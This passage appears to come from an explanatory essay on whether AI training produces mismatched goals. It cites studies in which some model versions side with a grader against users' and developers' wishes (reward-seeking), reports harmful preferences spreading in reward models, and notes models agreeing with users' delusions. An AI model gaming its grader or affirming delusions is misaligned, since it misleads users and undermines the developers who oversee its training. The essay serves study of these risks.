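A model that seeks high scores and a model that tries to do its task well behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by training models on invented documents in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what users or developers want. The researchers tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. These often sided with the grader, and did so more as training went on. In gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader was 33%. It rose to 86% in a copy deliberately trained to exploit flaws in grading. Because of how these models were trained, neither the o3 results nor the 86% figure shows how common reward-seeking is in finished products. The findings also fit the evolution analogy only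 in part, because a model that seeks its grader's approval is more like a person who wants reproductive fitness itself than one who wants sweets.

Training can also spread a preference beyond the cases it came from. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied reward models, which score the answers of other models. A reward model trained on harmful preferences extended them to unrelated, open-ended questions, while a benign control showed no such transfer. Language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs of answers did not come close to this result, so how far a preference spreads depends on the kind of model as well as the data. Intended behaviour can carry over too. The selective-breeding essay gives the example of models that recognise a distressed user's irrational belief and gently steer them back towards reality. However, it reports no measurements and says that the most common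 failure is to agree with the delusion.

### How much one case can show

Human evolution shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce capable minds that pursue others. But we can't estimate how likely AI training is to do the same from a single case, especially one produced by a rather different process.

Suppose that on one theory such processes produce mismatched goals 90% of the time, and on another, 10%. If the human case were a fair sample, it would favour the first theory by nine to one. Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that the human case is relevant. If it is not, human motives diverged from fitness for reasons specific to evolution, which would have had that effect 90% of the time whichever theory is true. The probability of the human outcome is still 0.9 on the first theory, but on the second it is now 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, so the evidence favours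 the first by only 1.8 to one. If Pope is entirely right, the human case is irrelevant and the ratio is one to one.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers can't rerun human evolution with one condition changed, but they can retrain a network that way, so experiments on networks are a better way to estimate them.
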